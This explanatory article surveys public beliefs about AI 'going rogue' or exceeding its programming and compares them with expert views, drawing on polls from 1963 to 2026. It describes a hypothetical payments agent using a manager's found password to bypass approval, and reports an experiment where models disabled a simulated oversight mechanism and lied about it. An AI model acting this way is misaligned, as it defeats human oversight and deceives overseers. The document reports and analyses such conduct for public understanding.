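# Public beliefs about AI going rogue and exceeding its programming, compared with expert views

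## What it means for a machine to go rogue or exceed its programming

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks people otherwise do by thinking, such as writing, planning or recognising a face. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, without another person directing it to. Many novels and films tell this story, but scientists have raised the concern too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, traces concern about losing control of machines to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing.

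Many people think a machine cannot go rogue or exceed its programming, because they believe it does only what its programmers told it to do. Even so, most Americans polled by autumn 2026 said they were worried about AI. Some experts regard AI as a tool that people can control, while others regard it as an agent that may escape control.

The phrase "exceed its programming" can mean two different things, and people can argue about it without noticing that they disagree on the meaning. Taken literally, it describes something that never happens, because a computer chip can only carry out its instructions. People usually use it for behaviour that a machine's makers did not write down, intend or foresee, which happens all the time.

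### Rogue AI, misuse and loss of control

Suppose a company pays its bills using an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a bank login. If a dishonest clerk tells the agent to pay a fake supplier and it does, that is misuse, which means people using AI to do harm. If the agent misreads a decimal point and pays £12,000 when the company owed £1,200, that is a malfunction, an outcome that nobody wanted and that the system was not pursuing. If the finance director types "clear all outstanding invoices by Friday", meaning that the agent should pay them, and it deletes them instead, the agent has obeyed a badly worded order.

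Now suppose the company requires a manager to approve every payment, and the manager is on holiday. The agent finds her password in an old email and approves the payments itself. Nobody told it to do this, and the rule existed to prevent it. The agent has gone rogue, even though the bills were genuine, the sums were small and it may feel nothing.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), sorts such cases in a similar way, by who, if anyone, intends the harm. Misuse occurs when a user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent, as when a hacker gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure. A mistake is harm that the system did not "know" would follow, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs repair. Misalignment, the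 category closest to rogue AI, occurs when the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they use "knowingly" very broadly, to include even a system in which training has merely left a harmful bias. They also warn that the categories overlap, since a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy it to computers outside the building.

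Going rogue is hardest to distinguish from following a badly worded order, because in both cases the machine does something that people did not want. Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), imagines people asking a very capable AI to fix climate change. It designs a virus that kills much of humanity, since humans are the main obstacle and the instructions did not make clear enough what counts as harm. One workable test is how the system responds when somebody objects. If a clearer instruction corrects the behaviour, the order was at fault. If the system works around the objection or hides what it is doing, the wording no longer explains its behaviour. Some real cases still have elements of both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a laboratory experiment in which researchers gave AI models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Models disabled a simulated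 oversight mechanism and made false statements about it when the researchers confronted them. The instruction partly explains the sabotage, but it explains the false statements less well.

Other writers draw the boundaries differently. Bengio reserves "potentially rogue AI" for autonomous systems that could catastrophically harm a large fraction of humanity, which would exclude the bill-paying agent. He also includes systems built for mass killing, although these are at least initially cases of misuse because a person ordered the killing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists loss of control under "malfunctions", alongside ordinary unreliability. Different documents can therefore classify the same event differently.

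Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It is different from going rogue. If a company's agent goes rogue while a manager is on holiday, and she changes her password and shuts it down when she returns, the company has lost control for a week at most. A company can also lose control of an agent that has never disobeyed. If it dismissed its accounts staff years ago and nobody there now understands how the bills get paid, it may be unable to correct the agent that pays them.

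Specialists call that second kind passive loss of control, and contrast it with active loss of control, in which the system itself undermines the measures meant to restrain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both by defining loss of control as advanced AI systems coming to operate outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it. It also reports that present systems use limited abilities of this sort in certain scenarios, but treats this as evidence about separate component abilities, not full loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, enough disruption can cause people to lose control without any machine gaining it.

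### The arguments that it cannot happen

According to the programming argument, a machine cannot go rogue because it can do only what it is programmed to do. This argument is older than the electronic computer. According to the no-wants argument, a machine cannot go rogue because it has no desires, feelings or consciousness. According to the off-switch argument, a machine cannot escape control because people can always stop or confine it.

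People often treat these arguments as one, but someone can reject one and keep the rest. If the programming argument or the no-wants argument is sound, rogue behaviour can never start, whereas if only the off-switch argument is sound, it might start but could not last. The off-switch argument would be correct about the bill-paying agent.

A system is goal-directed if it selects actions by their tendency to bring about some outcome, whether or not it feels anything. A chess program is goal-directed because it picks moves that tend towards checkmate, though nobody thinks it wants to win. Specialists disagree about whether to call this a "goal". In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgements of 272 experts, one participant attributed the harm to "human values imprinted into the model, not because AI has its own goals". Another replied,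 in effect, that a subtask on a checklist the system wrote for itself is a goal, however it came about, and can conflict with what a person wants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* avoids the dispute by defining abilities such as deception purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming that the system is conscious.

### One spam filter, built twice

The programming argument depends on what "programmed" means, and a spam filter is about the smallest program that shows the difficulty.

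Suppose a programmer writes a spam filter by hand, with a single rule that blocks any message containing "prize". Every decision the filter makes follows from that rule. It blocks "Claim your prize now", but also "Invoice for the school prize-giving". To stop it from blocking the second message, she has to change the rule.

For the other version, she writes a procedure instead of rules about particular words. Each word gets a number, called a weight, and the filter blocks a message if the weights of its words add up to more than 1.0. All the weights start at zero. She then runs the procedure on a few thousand messages that users have already sorted into spam and genuine mail. Whenever the filter misclassifies a message, the procedure shifts the weights of that message's words slightly in the direction that reduces the error. At the end, "prize" has a weight of +1.2 and "invoice" has a weight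 of −0.8. (To keep the example simple, every other word stays at zero.) Nobody wrote those two numbers, and the programmer may never have thought about invoices.

This filter still blocks "Claim your prize now", which scores 1.2. It delivers the school's message, because 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4.

Fraudsters then start sending messages such as "Pay this invoice to release your prize", which also score 0.4 and get through. Users mark them as spam, and the programmer runs the same procedure on the new examples. Suppose it adds 0.1 to the weight of each word in a spam message that the filter missed. The first example moves the weights to +1.3 and −0.7, for a total of 0.6. The next two raise the total to 0.8 and then 1.0. The total must be above 1.0 to be caught, so a fourth correction follows, which leaves the weights at +1.6 and −0.4.

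| The message contains | Written rule | Learned weights | Learned weights after the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| "prize" only | block | 1.2, block | 1.6, block |
| "prize" and "invoice" | block | 0.4, deliver | 1.2, block |
| "invoice" only | deliver | −0.8, deliver | −0.4, deliver |

The filter now stops the fraudsters, but it also stops the school's invoice, which it delivered the week before. The program's code has not changed. It still adds some numbers and compares the total with 1.0, as its programmer wrote it to do. But she never wrote a rule to block invoices from schools or decided that the filter should block them.

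The learned filter is a trained model, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers adjusted automatically in response to data or rewards rather than written by hand. Today's chatbots run on much larger trained models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers pass billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound through a network of connected nodes, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the output is wrong. This first stage takes weeks or months. Later, the developers reward outputs that people prefer, or answers that a computer can check, and penalise the rest. Bengio writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that engineers design how the system learns but do not directly design its behaviour.

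Real models are harder to inspect than the toy example, where anyone can look at two weights and see why the school's invoice went missing. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a developer's account of its own Claude models, says that the strategies a model learns in training arrive "inscrutable" to the people who built it. So developers find out what a model has learned largely by testing it, and tests can mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always in the same place, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. Until then, "fetch the coin" and "go to that place" had produced identical behaviour, so training could not favour one over the other.

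Commercial AI products combine trained models with ordinary written software. In a chatbot, that software connects the model to a chat window, the web and other tools. People wrote it line by line, so the everyday picture of a programmed machine is roughly right for that part of the product.

### What a survey question measures

Surveys can measure how many people accept the programming argument or fear a rogue AI, but the results depend heavily on how the question is asked. For example, someone who thinks there is about a 5% chance that an AI system will escape human control in her lifetime, and that it would be a calamity if one did, could tell a survey that she is worried about this even though she doesn't expect it to happen.

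A survey respondent asked whether she agrees that "AI will escape human control" might disagree because she thinks it unlikely. Such questions measure whether people accept a given statement, but reveal little about how sure they are or how much they care. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them.

Another pollster might ask a respondent how worried she is. If she thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance of calamity, she may say she is very worried, because that chance is frightening. Her level of worry reflects both how likely she thinks the calamity is and how bad it would be. If the question mentions only "AI", she might instead be worried about something else, such as losing her job.

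When asked for a probability, she says 5%. Her answer separates how likely she thinks the event is from how much she dreads it, but the figure would change with the time span and the exact event in the question. Many people never assign probabilities to such events.

A forced-choice question makes her pick between "AI does only what it is programmed to do" and "AI can act on its own". She picks the first because it is closer to her view on most days, so her estimate of one chance in twenty is not recorded. The last question is open-ended: "What, if anything, concerns you about AI?" Respondents answer in their own words, and researchers then sort the answers into themes. She mentions telephone scams. An open-ended question measures what comes to mind first, so a person who doesn't mention rogue AI may still believe it could happen.

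So a woman whose opinion stays the same counts as a sceptic in two of these surveys and as deeply alarmed in another. The results of one survey cannot be converted into those of another. If 60% of a country is worried about AI losing its restraints and 5% bring the subject up unprompted, the two figures do not conflict, and neither is a truer measure of public concern.

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, stresses that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. Yet in the 189 opinion studies it covers, 88% of the questions dealt with thinking and only 4% with feeling. Researchers also largely lack established measures they can reuse across studies. Sampling varies too. Of 112 studies in the same database, 43% recruited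 people online without trying to match the wider population, and 18% used random sampling, which best supports conclusions about that population.

Quoting only some of the answers to a survey question can mislead. Dreksler and colleagues give a British example from the Office for National Statistics, in which 28% of adults thought that AI had more risks than benefits, 14% thought the opposite, and 43% thought the risks and benefits were equal. Leaving out the last figure would make pessimists look like a two-to-one majority. Comparisons are safest between groups that answered the same question, with the same options, at about the same time, but surveys of the public and of AI experts seldom meet that condition.

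## How many people think a machine does only what it is programmed to do

Few people say unprompted that a machine does only what it is programmed to do, but about a third of American adults choose an answer close to this when a pollster offers it as an option.

The best evidence of what people say unprompted comes from those who reject a well-known warning about AI. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement, now often called the extinction statement. In it, CAIS urged the world to make preventing human extinction from AI a priority and compared the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Most Americans agree with the statement when polled. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (2023) examines the minority who do not.

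The researchers recruited 1,101 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They asked each person to say whether they agreed with the statement and to explain briefly why. In this sample 31.2% disagreed, and the researchers analysed their 342 explanations. One researcher sorted these into themes and a colleague checked the sorting. They classified each explanation by what the person had written, even where it seemed to imply more, and could assign it to several themes.

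Rethink Priorities gives each theme as a share of the people who disagreed. The last column converts these figures to shares of all 1,101 respondents.

| Theme | Typical claim | Share of those who disagreed | Share of everyone surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | Climate change, war or pandemics matter more | 36% | 11.2% |
| Not extinction | AI will not wipe people out, though it may do other harm | 23.4% | 7.3% |
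| Not yet | AI is no threat at present | 21.6% | 6.7% |
| Control | AI will stay under human control | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| Benefits | AI will do a lot of good | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| Not capable | AI lacks the intelligence, feelings or independence to do harm | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| Science fiction | The fear comes from films | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| Not physical | AI has no body | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The argument that a machine does only what it is programmed to do falls under "control". About 30 people, or 2.7% of the whole sample, gave an answer of that kind. One of them wrote that AI "will only do as programed".

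Even those 30 people did not all make the same argument. One made the off-switch argument, asking why the computer running a dangerous AI "cannot just be shut off". Another expected regulation to keep AI in check, which is a prediction about governments rather than machines. Rethink Priorities prints ten of the control answers, and five of them mention programming, though not all in the same sense. One person wrote that "Humans will always have the ability to program AI". This means that people can go on correcting the machine, which could be true even if it has already done something its makers never foresaw. The programmer of the learned spam filter, for example, could retrain it whenever she liked, but the school's invoice still went missing.

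The "not capable" theme is closest to the argument that AI has no wants. One respondent thought AI was unlikely to have a reason to take over because such systems "don't experience actual emotion". About 17 people gave answers that fit this theme, though some were talking about intelligence rather than feelings.

### Why the unprompted figure is too low

More than 2.7% of Americans may believe the programming argument. The statement mentions pandemics and nuclear war, which led many people to compare AI with them. One complete answer was "It's not nuclear war bad." Someone who disagrees because she thinks nuclear war matters more may also believe that computers only follow instructions, but she has no reason to say so.

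The researchers also analysed only the explanations of people who disagreed with the extinction statement, so they did not count people who supported it but also believed that AI does exactly what its programmers tell it to do. Someone might hold both views because they fear misuse, such as a terrorist or a dictator telling AI to do harm.

Some remarks about the limits of machines appear under other themes. One respondent who blamed the films wrote that AIs "are computers and work off programs", but conceded that they are taught to learn. Another, listed under "not yet", thought AI was not intelligent enough to make its own decisions. Neither respondent quite made the programming argument, but both had a similar view of machines.

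The sample was also young. Half of those who disagreed were 30 or under, and Rethink Priorities did not weight the answers to match the population. Among these respondents, 43.3% of the younger half mentioned other priorities, the most common theme, compared with 27.8% of the older half. An older sample might therefore have given fewer answers about climate change, and other reasons might have made up a larger share.

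Rethink Priorities cautions that people in any study of this kind may not know why they hold an opinion, and may write down a reason they thought of afterwards. If so, persuading someone that the programming argument is wrong might not change their opinion of the extinction statement.

So 2.7% is best read as a rough minimum for the share of people who hold the wider belief that AI will stay under control. Even fewer people volunteered the programming argument itself.

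### How people think a chatbot works

The numbers are much larger when people choose from a list of answers. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm, surveyed 2,301 American adults and weighted the results to represent the country. They released the full data, and *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analysed the questions about how chatbots work. About 30% of respondents used chatbots at least sometimes, and 42% had never tried one.

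Most people (86%) correctly said that a chatbot writes and answers questions with text, but they were much less sure how it does this.

| Question | Answer chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How does AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text | 39% |
| | Programmers wrote down rules for how to write | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |
| What does it do when someone asks it a question? | It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
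| | It guesses what words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| | It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| | A human in the background writes the answer | 6% |

The 33% who chose "programmers wrote down rules for how to write" are the closest these surveys come to counting people who accept the programming argument. They picture a chatbot as a much larger version of the hand-written spam filter. Another 23% think people typed in the answers, so 56% in total believe that people directly supplied what the machine knows about writing.

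Still, the survey asked only how the machine works. The 33% accepted the programming argument's premise, that people wrote the machine's rules, but not necessarily its conclusion, that it cannot go rogue. They could include an accountant who has seen a payroll program pay everyone twice, and who is sure both that programmers wrote every rule in a chatbot and that one of those rules will someday cause a disaster.

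The second question is harder to interpret. If a chatbot looks up its answers, somebody must have stored each one beforehand, and it is hard to imagine such a system deceiving its owner or making plans. A chatbot that follows a prewritten script would be even more limited. 66% of respondents chose one of these two answers, and both are consistent with the belief that a machine does only what it is programmed to do.

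Those answers don't require that belief, though. Many chatbots now search the web before they reply, so a person who says "it looks things up" may be fairly describing what she saw on the screen. Someone can also think that chatbots work from a database while believing that a military drone or a future AI system works differently. The question was about answering a prompt, which is only one of the things that AI systems do.

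The 28% who chose word prediction, the most accurate answer on the list, may also believe that AI can do only what it was built to do. People often say there is nothing to fear from AI because it only guesses the next word. One participant in the Rethink Priorities study made a similar point, writing that AI is currently "just taking information and rewriting it". Knowing how a chatbot produces text is not enough to determine what it could do if someone gave it access to a bank account.

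Some respondents were presumably guessing, since 42% of the sample had never used a chatbot and the four published answers to the second question add up to 100%, with no share for people who did not know. But random guessing cannot explain the database's large lead. About a quarter of random guessers would have picked the human in the background, and only 6% of the sample chose that answer, so random guessers can't have made up more than about 24% of the sample.

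Many people's beliefs about how chatbots work are also not very consistent. In the same survey, 51% knew that an AI "hallucination" means that the system has made something up, while 66% said that a chatbot retrieves stored answers or follows a script. At least 17% must therefore have given both responses, which are hard to reconcile because a system that retrieves stored answers or follows a script would not normally make things up. These people probably have no worked-out theory of chatbots and choose whatever description suits the question, so one answer is weak evidence of what else they believe.

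Regular chatbot users gave almost the same answers as everyone else about what happens when someone asks a chatbot a question, with 27% choosing word prediction and 44% choosing the database. This is perhaps because a fluent paragraph looks the same on the screen whether the machine composed it or copied it. On the question of how AI learns to write, however, Mishra found that frequent users and college graduates were more likely to answer correctly. Older people tended to say that programmers wrote the rules, while Generation Z, the youngest adults, most often gave the right answer. This is another reason to suspect that the young sample in the Rethink Priorities study contained a smaller share of believers in the programming argument than the country as a whole.

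### What a direct question would have to ask

Rethink Priorities suggested in 2023 that somebody should measure how many people think an AI could not do anything without a human telling it to. The Searchlight survey did not ask this, but it did ask a related question about how people think a chatbot learned to write. The answers do not show whether people think AI could act against its makers' wishes.

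The wording of a direct poll question would matter a great deal, because people could agree that "AI can do only what it is programmed to do" and mean different things. A software engineer might well agree because a chip only executes the instructions it is given. Someone else might agree, meaning that AI will never surprise the people who built it. Only the second claim, if true, would be a reason to stop worrying.

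A better question would describe a behaviour and ask whether it is possible, such as "Could an AI system do something that its developers did not intend and had tried to prevent, even if nobody told it to?" The engineer and her neighbour would probably answer differently. The question would also identify people like the retired accountant, who thinks that programmers wrote all the rules but expects trouble anyway. People who answered no could then say why, which would separate the argument that machines only follow their programming from the arguments that they have no wants or can be switched off.

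### Surveys about computers, 1963 to 1983

Robert Lee, a social psychologist at IBM, ran what later researchers in this field regard as the first American survey of what people thought of computers. He carried it out in 1963, sixty years before the extinction statement, but did not publish it until 1970 (Sanvitale, 2019, *Fear of Falling Behind and the Medicalization of Computer Attitudes*).

Lee's work became known for two images of the computer, which *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, an Australian study of 1983, describes as "beneficial tools of mankind" and "awesome thinking machines". These roughly match the two sides of today's argument, since a thinking machine, unlike a tool, might not do what its owner wants. Experts divide in a similar way. Lee worked for a company that sold computers, and the subjects of the first two favourable statements in his questionnaire, scientific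 progress and the space programme, may have affected the results. Sanvitale points out that both were favourite themes of the Cold War. An American in 1963 would have found such statements hard to disagree with.

A Canadian survey from 1971 suggests that the same person could easily hold both of these views, although the Australian study presents them as alternatives. *Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies* (Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson, 1987) combines the two, summarising Lee's result as people seeing the computer as an awesome but useful machine.

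*The Public Looks at Computer Services* (Social Survey Research Centre, 1972) was a report for Canada's Department of Communications, which wanted to know whether people would accept a computer terminal at home. Interviewers questioned 1,030 people across the country in June 1971. Only 13% thought they had had direct contact with a computer, although 72% had received something printed by one, most often a bill.

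When asked what a computer was, 60% of respondents chose a very efficient mathematical machine and 19% called it another appliance. Another 16% chose an intelligent machine, and fewer than half of those thought it more intelligent than the average person. When asked more directly, 14% agreed that computers can think the way humans can and 77% disagreed.

About four Canadians in five saw the computer as a calculator or a kind of stove. Yet 53% of them all agreed that there is almost no limit to what computers can do, and 35% thought that computers could make some important decisions better than people. Since 77% denied that computers think as humans do, at least 30% of the sample must have held that view and also agreed that computers have almost no limits. People who say that a machine cannot think may still believe that it is powerful, and survey questions about thinking alone will not show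 this.

They may still have feared computers. In the same survey, 28% thought that computers would take over people's personal lives, and about 70% agreed that computers can cause serious errors because they don't take human factors into account. The fear of such errors is compatible with the argument that a machine does only what it is programmed to do, and arguably depends on it. For example, a machine that only follows its instructions will send a final demand to a widow if nobody has entered her husband's death.

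The researchers also ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people tend to answer in the same direction. People who agreed that computers would take over personal lives also tended to agree that computers would cause unemployment, make people think less, threaten family life and turn individuals into numbers. The statement that computers can think as humans do fell into a different group, alongside statements about accuracy and good decision-making. This suggests that Canadians who feared a takeover were worried about what a computerised society would do to them, and little about whether the machine had a mind. However, the grouping was loose. The seven groups together explained only 53% of the variation in the answers, which the Social Survey Research Centre attributed partly to public confusion about computers.

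In earlier group discussions and interviews in Toronto and Montreal, some people in Montreal called the computer "la savante", the learned one, and expected it to provide unbiased information. The researchers thought that its impersonal image let people forget the unseen programmer. This attitude is almost the reverse of the argument that a machine does only what it is programmed to do, which depends on remembering the programmer. Only a few dozen people took part, and the researchers treated this stage as no more than a rough guide.

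In 1971, the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS) and *Time* magazine ran a national survey in the United States. According to Reese and colleagues, a little over half of the respondents thought that computers were dehumanising people and making them too dependent, while a larger share believed that computers would improve life. Canadians held a similar mixture of views. The American results give little indication of whether people thought a computer could act on its own.

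The clearest early support for the view of the computer as a tool came from a much less reliable survey. *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (Ahl, 1976) reports answers that *Creative Computing*, a magazine for computer enthusiasts, collected from 843 people in the United States and Germany between February and July 1975. Of the adults, 72.6% agreed that computers are "a tool just like a hammer or lathe" and 14.7% disagreed. Among young people, 61.3% agreed and 23.4% disagreed.

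Those respondents were far from representative of either country, since about a third had training or experience in computing. The article is also inconsistent about how many were young people. The text gives the figure as 36%, but the table of results lists 543 young people and only 300 adults. Ahl compares his results with the AFIPS/*Time* survey and finds that the share of adults who thought computers dehumanise society fell from 54% to 37% in four years, but most of that change could easily come from surveying different kinds of people.

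Another of the magazine's statements, that programmers and operators make mistakes but computers are mostly free of error, is closer to the programming argument. Two-thirds of adults agreed, as did 72.3% of young people, and Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) marked agreement as the correct answer. On this view, whenever something goes wrong, a person has given the machine a bad instruction. This was a sensible belief about a payroll computer in 1975, but it does not hold for the learned spam filter, which lost the school's invoice without any such instruction.

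None of the magazine's 17 statements covered whether a computer can do only what its programmers tell it to do, but an article in its 1977 anthology treated this belief as a widespread myth. The article described the myth as the idea that a computer is an obedient slave which "can do only what it is told to do" (Creative Computing, 1977). The writer considered it more persistent and more damaging than the idea that computers only do arithmetic. This is one writer's impression, not a poll result, but it shows that the programming argument was familiar enough to irritate enthusiasts almost half a century before chatbots became widely used.

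By the end of the 1970s pollsters had become more interested in what organisations might do with computers. *US weighs computers*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in January 1980, reported on a national survey by Louis Harris. In it, 60% of Americans thought computers had improved life, and slightly more than half considered them a threat to privacy. Eighty per cent thought computers made it easier to get confidential information improperly, which is a worry about misuse.

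The Australian study of 1983 found people anxious about losing their jobs, dehumanisation and computers' control over their lives. It suggested that attitudes might have changed since Lee's survey, but the different country and questionnaire could also explain the contrast. Fear of control by computers can mean fear of a machine that acts by itself or fear of an institution, such as a bank or tax office, that acts through one. The Canadians of 1971 seem mostly to have had institutions in mind.

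## How many people worry that AI will act on its own

Most Americans polled in September 2026 worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and an even larger share worried about what people would do with it. Polls on whether AI could wipe out humanity have produced figures from 4% to 73%, largely because pollsters asked different questions.

### The polls of autumn 2026

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) is the poll that comes closest to asking about rogue AI. From 16 to 18 September, the polling company YouGov interviewed 2,051 American adults and weighted the sample to match the country. Most worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people will use the models to harm others. The first worry is close to the definition of a rogue AI, but it leaves out cases like the bill-paying agent, which broke a rule without hurting anyone.

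Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked American adults about human survival instead. It found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten it (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned), while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Because the question said "could potentially", respondents only had to think a threat was possible and dislike the idea to say they were concerned. The question also did not specify how the threat would arise, so the 73% would include someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus, which is misuse rather than AI acting on its own.

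Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 American adults for *Politico* between 13 and 15 September. It found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, including 17% who thought this almost certain, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one (The Blaze, *Most think AI could do this to humanity*, 2026). Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, and 26% of respondents considered the AI industry's own warnings a marketing stunt (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

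In an October poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and the polling firm Ipsos, 33% of respondents saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), of many jobs disappearing (65%) and of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%).

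The results of these three polls are more similar than their headlines make them appear. About a third of Americans gave the more alarmed answers, with 38% very concerned, 37% seeing at least a significant risk, and 33% seeing a high one. The Quinnipiac and Public First polls show a majority only if you include people who were "somewhat" concerned or saw a "moderate" risk.

Two other polls measure this worry less directly. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Quinnipiac's figure is the same, but this is a coincidence, since "serious harm" could include fraud or mass unemployment. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought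 it would be bad.

Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, which suggests that many do not take that control for granted. But this is weak evidence, because people call most desirable things important when a pollster reads out a list. About as many said the same about protecting the country's workers.

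Democrats and Republicans differ more on some questions than on others. CBS News found that views did not closely follow age or partisanship. In the ABC News poll, however, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The gap was similar in a September poll by YouGov and *The Economist*, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

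### What people mean when they put misuse first

Quinnipiac also asked Americans which of two threats concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would happen.

Respondents were only ranking two dangers, so the 52% who worried less about AI acting on its own may still think it can happen, just as a homeowner who worries more about burglars than about fire may still buy a smoke alarm.

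Quinnipiac's two questions together limit how many people could be denying the danger. If 73% were concerned about human survival and 52% ranked misuse first, at least 25% of the whole sample must have done both. Some of them may have thought that only misuse could threaten humanity, and others may have feared autonomous agents almost as much as misuse. The forced choice doesn't distinguish between these groups. CBS News avoided the problem by asking about each danger separately, and found a majority worried about each.

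People can have sensible reasons to rank misuse first. They have met fraudsters and read about hostile governments, but few have met an AI agent that disobeyed its owner. A person might think misuse and disobedient AI are equally terrible but expect misuse to come sooner.

Thirty-three percent of the country is a large share to consider autonomous agents the *greater* danger, given that the alternative covered everything that criminals, companies and armies might do with AI. Unless they answered carelessly, these people presumably don't believe that a machine does only what someone tells it to do.

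The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that when American voters had to choose whether economic disruption or AI falling out of human control worried them more, they leaned towards economic disruption. Rogue AI therefore ranks below misuse in one poll and below economic disruption in another. Neither ranking shows how worried people are about rogue AI.

### How the question changes the answer

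In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction, with no time limit. Later that month, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 US adults its own versions of the question and adjusted the answers to represent the country.

| Question in April 2023 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is extinction from AI, at any time? (YouGov) | Very or somewhat likely | 44% |
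| How likely is it in the next 50 years? (Rethink Priorities) | Moderately likely or more | 22% |
| How likely is it in the next 10 years? (Rethink Priorities) | Moderately likely or more | 9% |
| Which of these is the most likely cause of extinction? (Rethink Priorities) | AI | 4% |
| How much do you worry about AI in daily life? (Rethink Priorities) | A fair amount or more | 28% |

The time limit does not explain the whole fall from 44% to 9%, because the samples and answer options also differed. But people given no deadline can consider the distant future, and when Rethink Priorities asked the same people about the next 10 years and the next 50, more than twice as many saw a moderate chance over the longer period.

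The 4% in the table comes from a ranking in which AI came below nuclear war (42%), climate change, asteroid impacts and pandemics (8%).

Everyday worry about AI was low. Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all about its negative effects, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. Yet most Americans agreed with the extinction statement when polled later that year. People can agree that the world should prevent something terrible and still rarely think about it, as most do with nuclear war.

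Some people may also have understated their fears to avoid looking hysterical. To check, the researchers asked people to guess how many other Americans saw at least a moderate chance of extinction within ten years. The median guess was 13%, slightly higher than the 9% who reported that view themselves. This may mean that some people hid their fears, but Rethink Priorities points out that they may instead have overestimated how much others worry.

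In 2026, many people still believed AI was dangerous without giving the danger much weight. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. In the poll, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters said extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue, so only about 2% did both.

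Saying that voters don't care about AI goes too far, though. They could choose only two issues, and someone who cannot pay the rent may choose prices as one of them while still fearing AI. Many of the 27% may also never have considered the question until a pollster asked it. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that polls on such an unfamiliar subject may collect "pseudo-opinions", which people form on the spot.

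The way pollsters describe AI can also change the answers, since a computer that thinks for itself sounds much more like a rogue AI than a tool that recommends films. Early in 2023, Monmouth University introduced AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Rethink Priorities did not use that description and found 48%. The description may account for only part of the difference, because Rethink Priorities also let people choose between more degrees of good and harm, and Monmouth surveyed only 805 people.

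Machines acting alone are not prominent among the fears people describe in their own words. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on polling of more than 10,000 Americans from April to August that year, found that two-thirds did not trust AI to be safe. The main reasons they gave were inaccurate information, malicious use and too little regulation. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press in October 2026 that his chief concern was job losses, including his own. He also brought up *The Terminator*, a film about killer robots, and said of AI, "It's going to evolve."

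### What changed after July 2026

Fear of powerful AI predates today's chatbots. *'Scary Robots'* analyses a nationally representative British survey from 2018–19 that showed people eight common stories about the future of AI, half of them hopeful and half fearful. Respondents were more excited than concerned about only two, in which AI made life easier or longer. Stories about automation were the best known, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. Respondents also felt they had no control over how AI developed. They blamed companies and governments for this, or thought that technology advances whatever anyone does.

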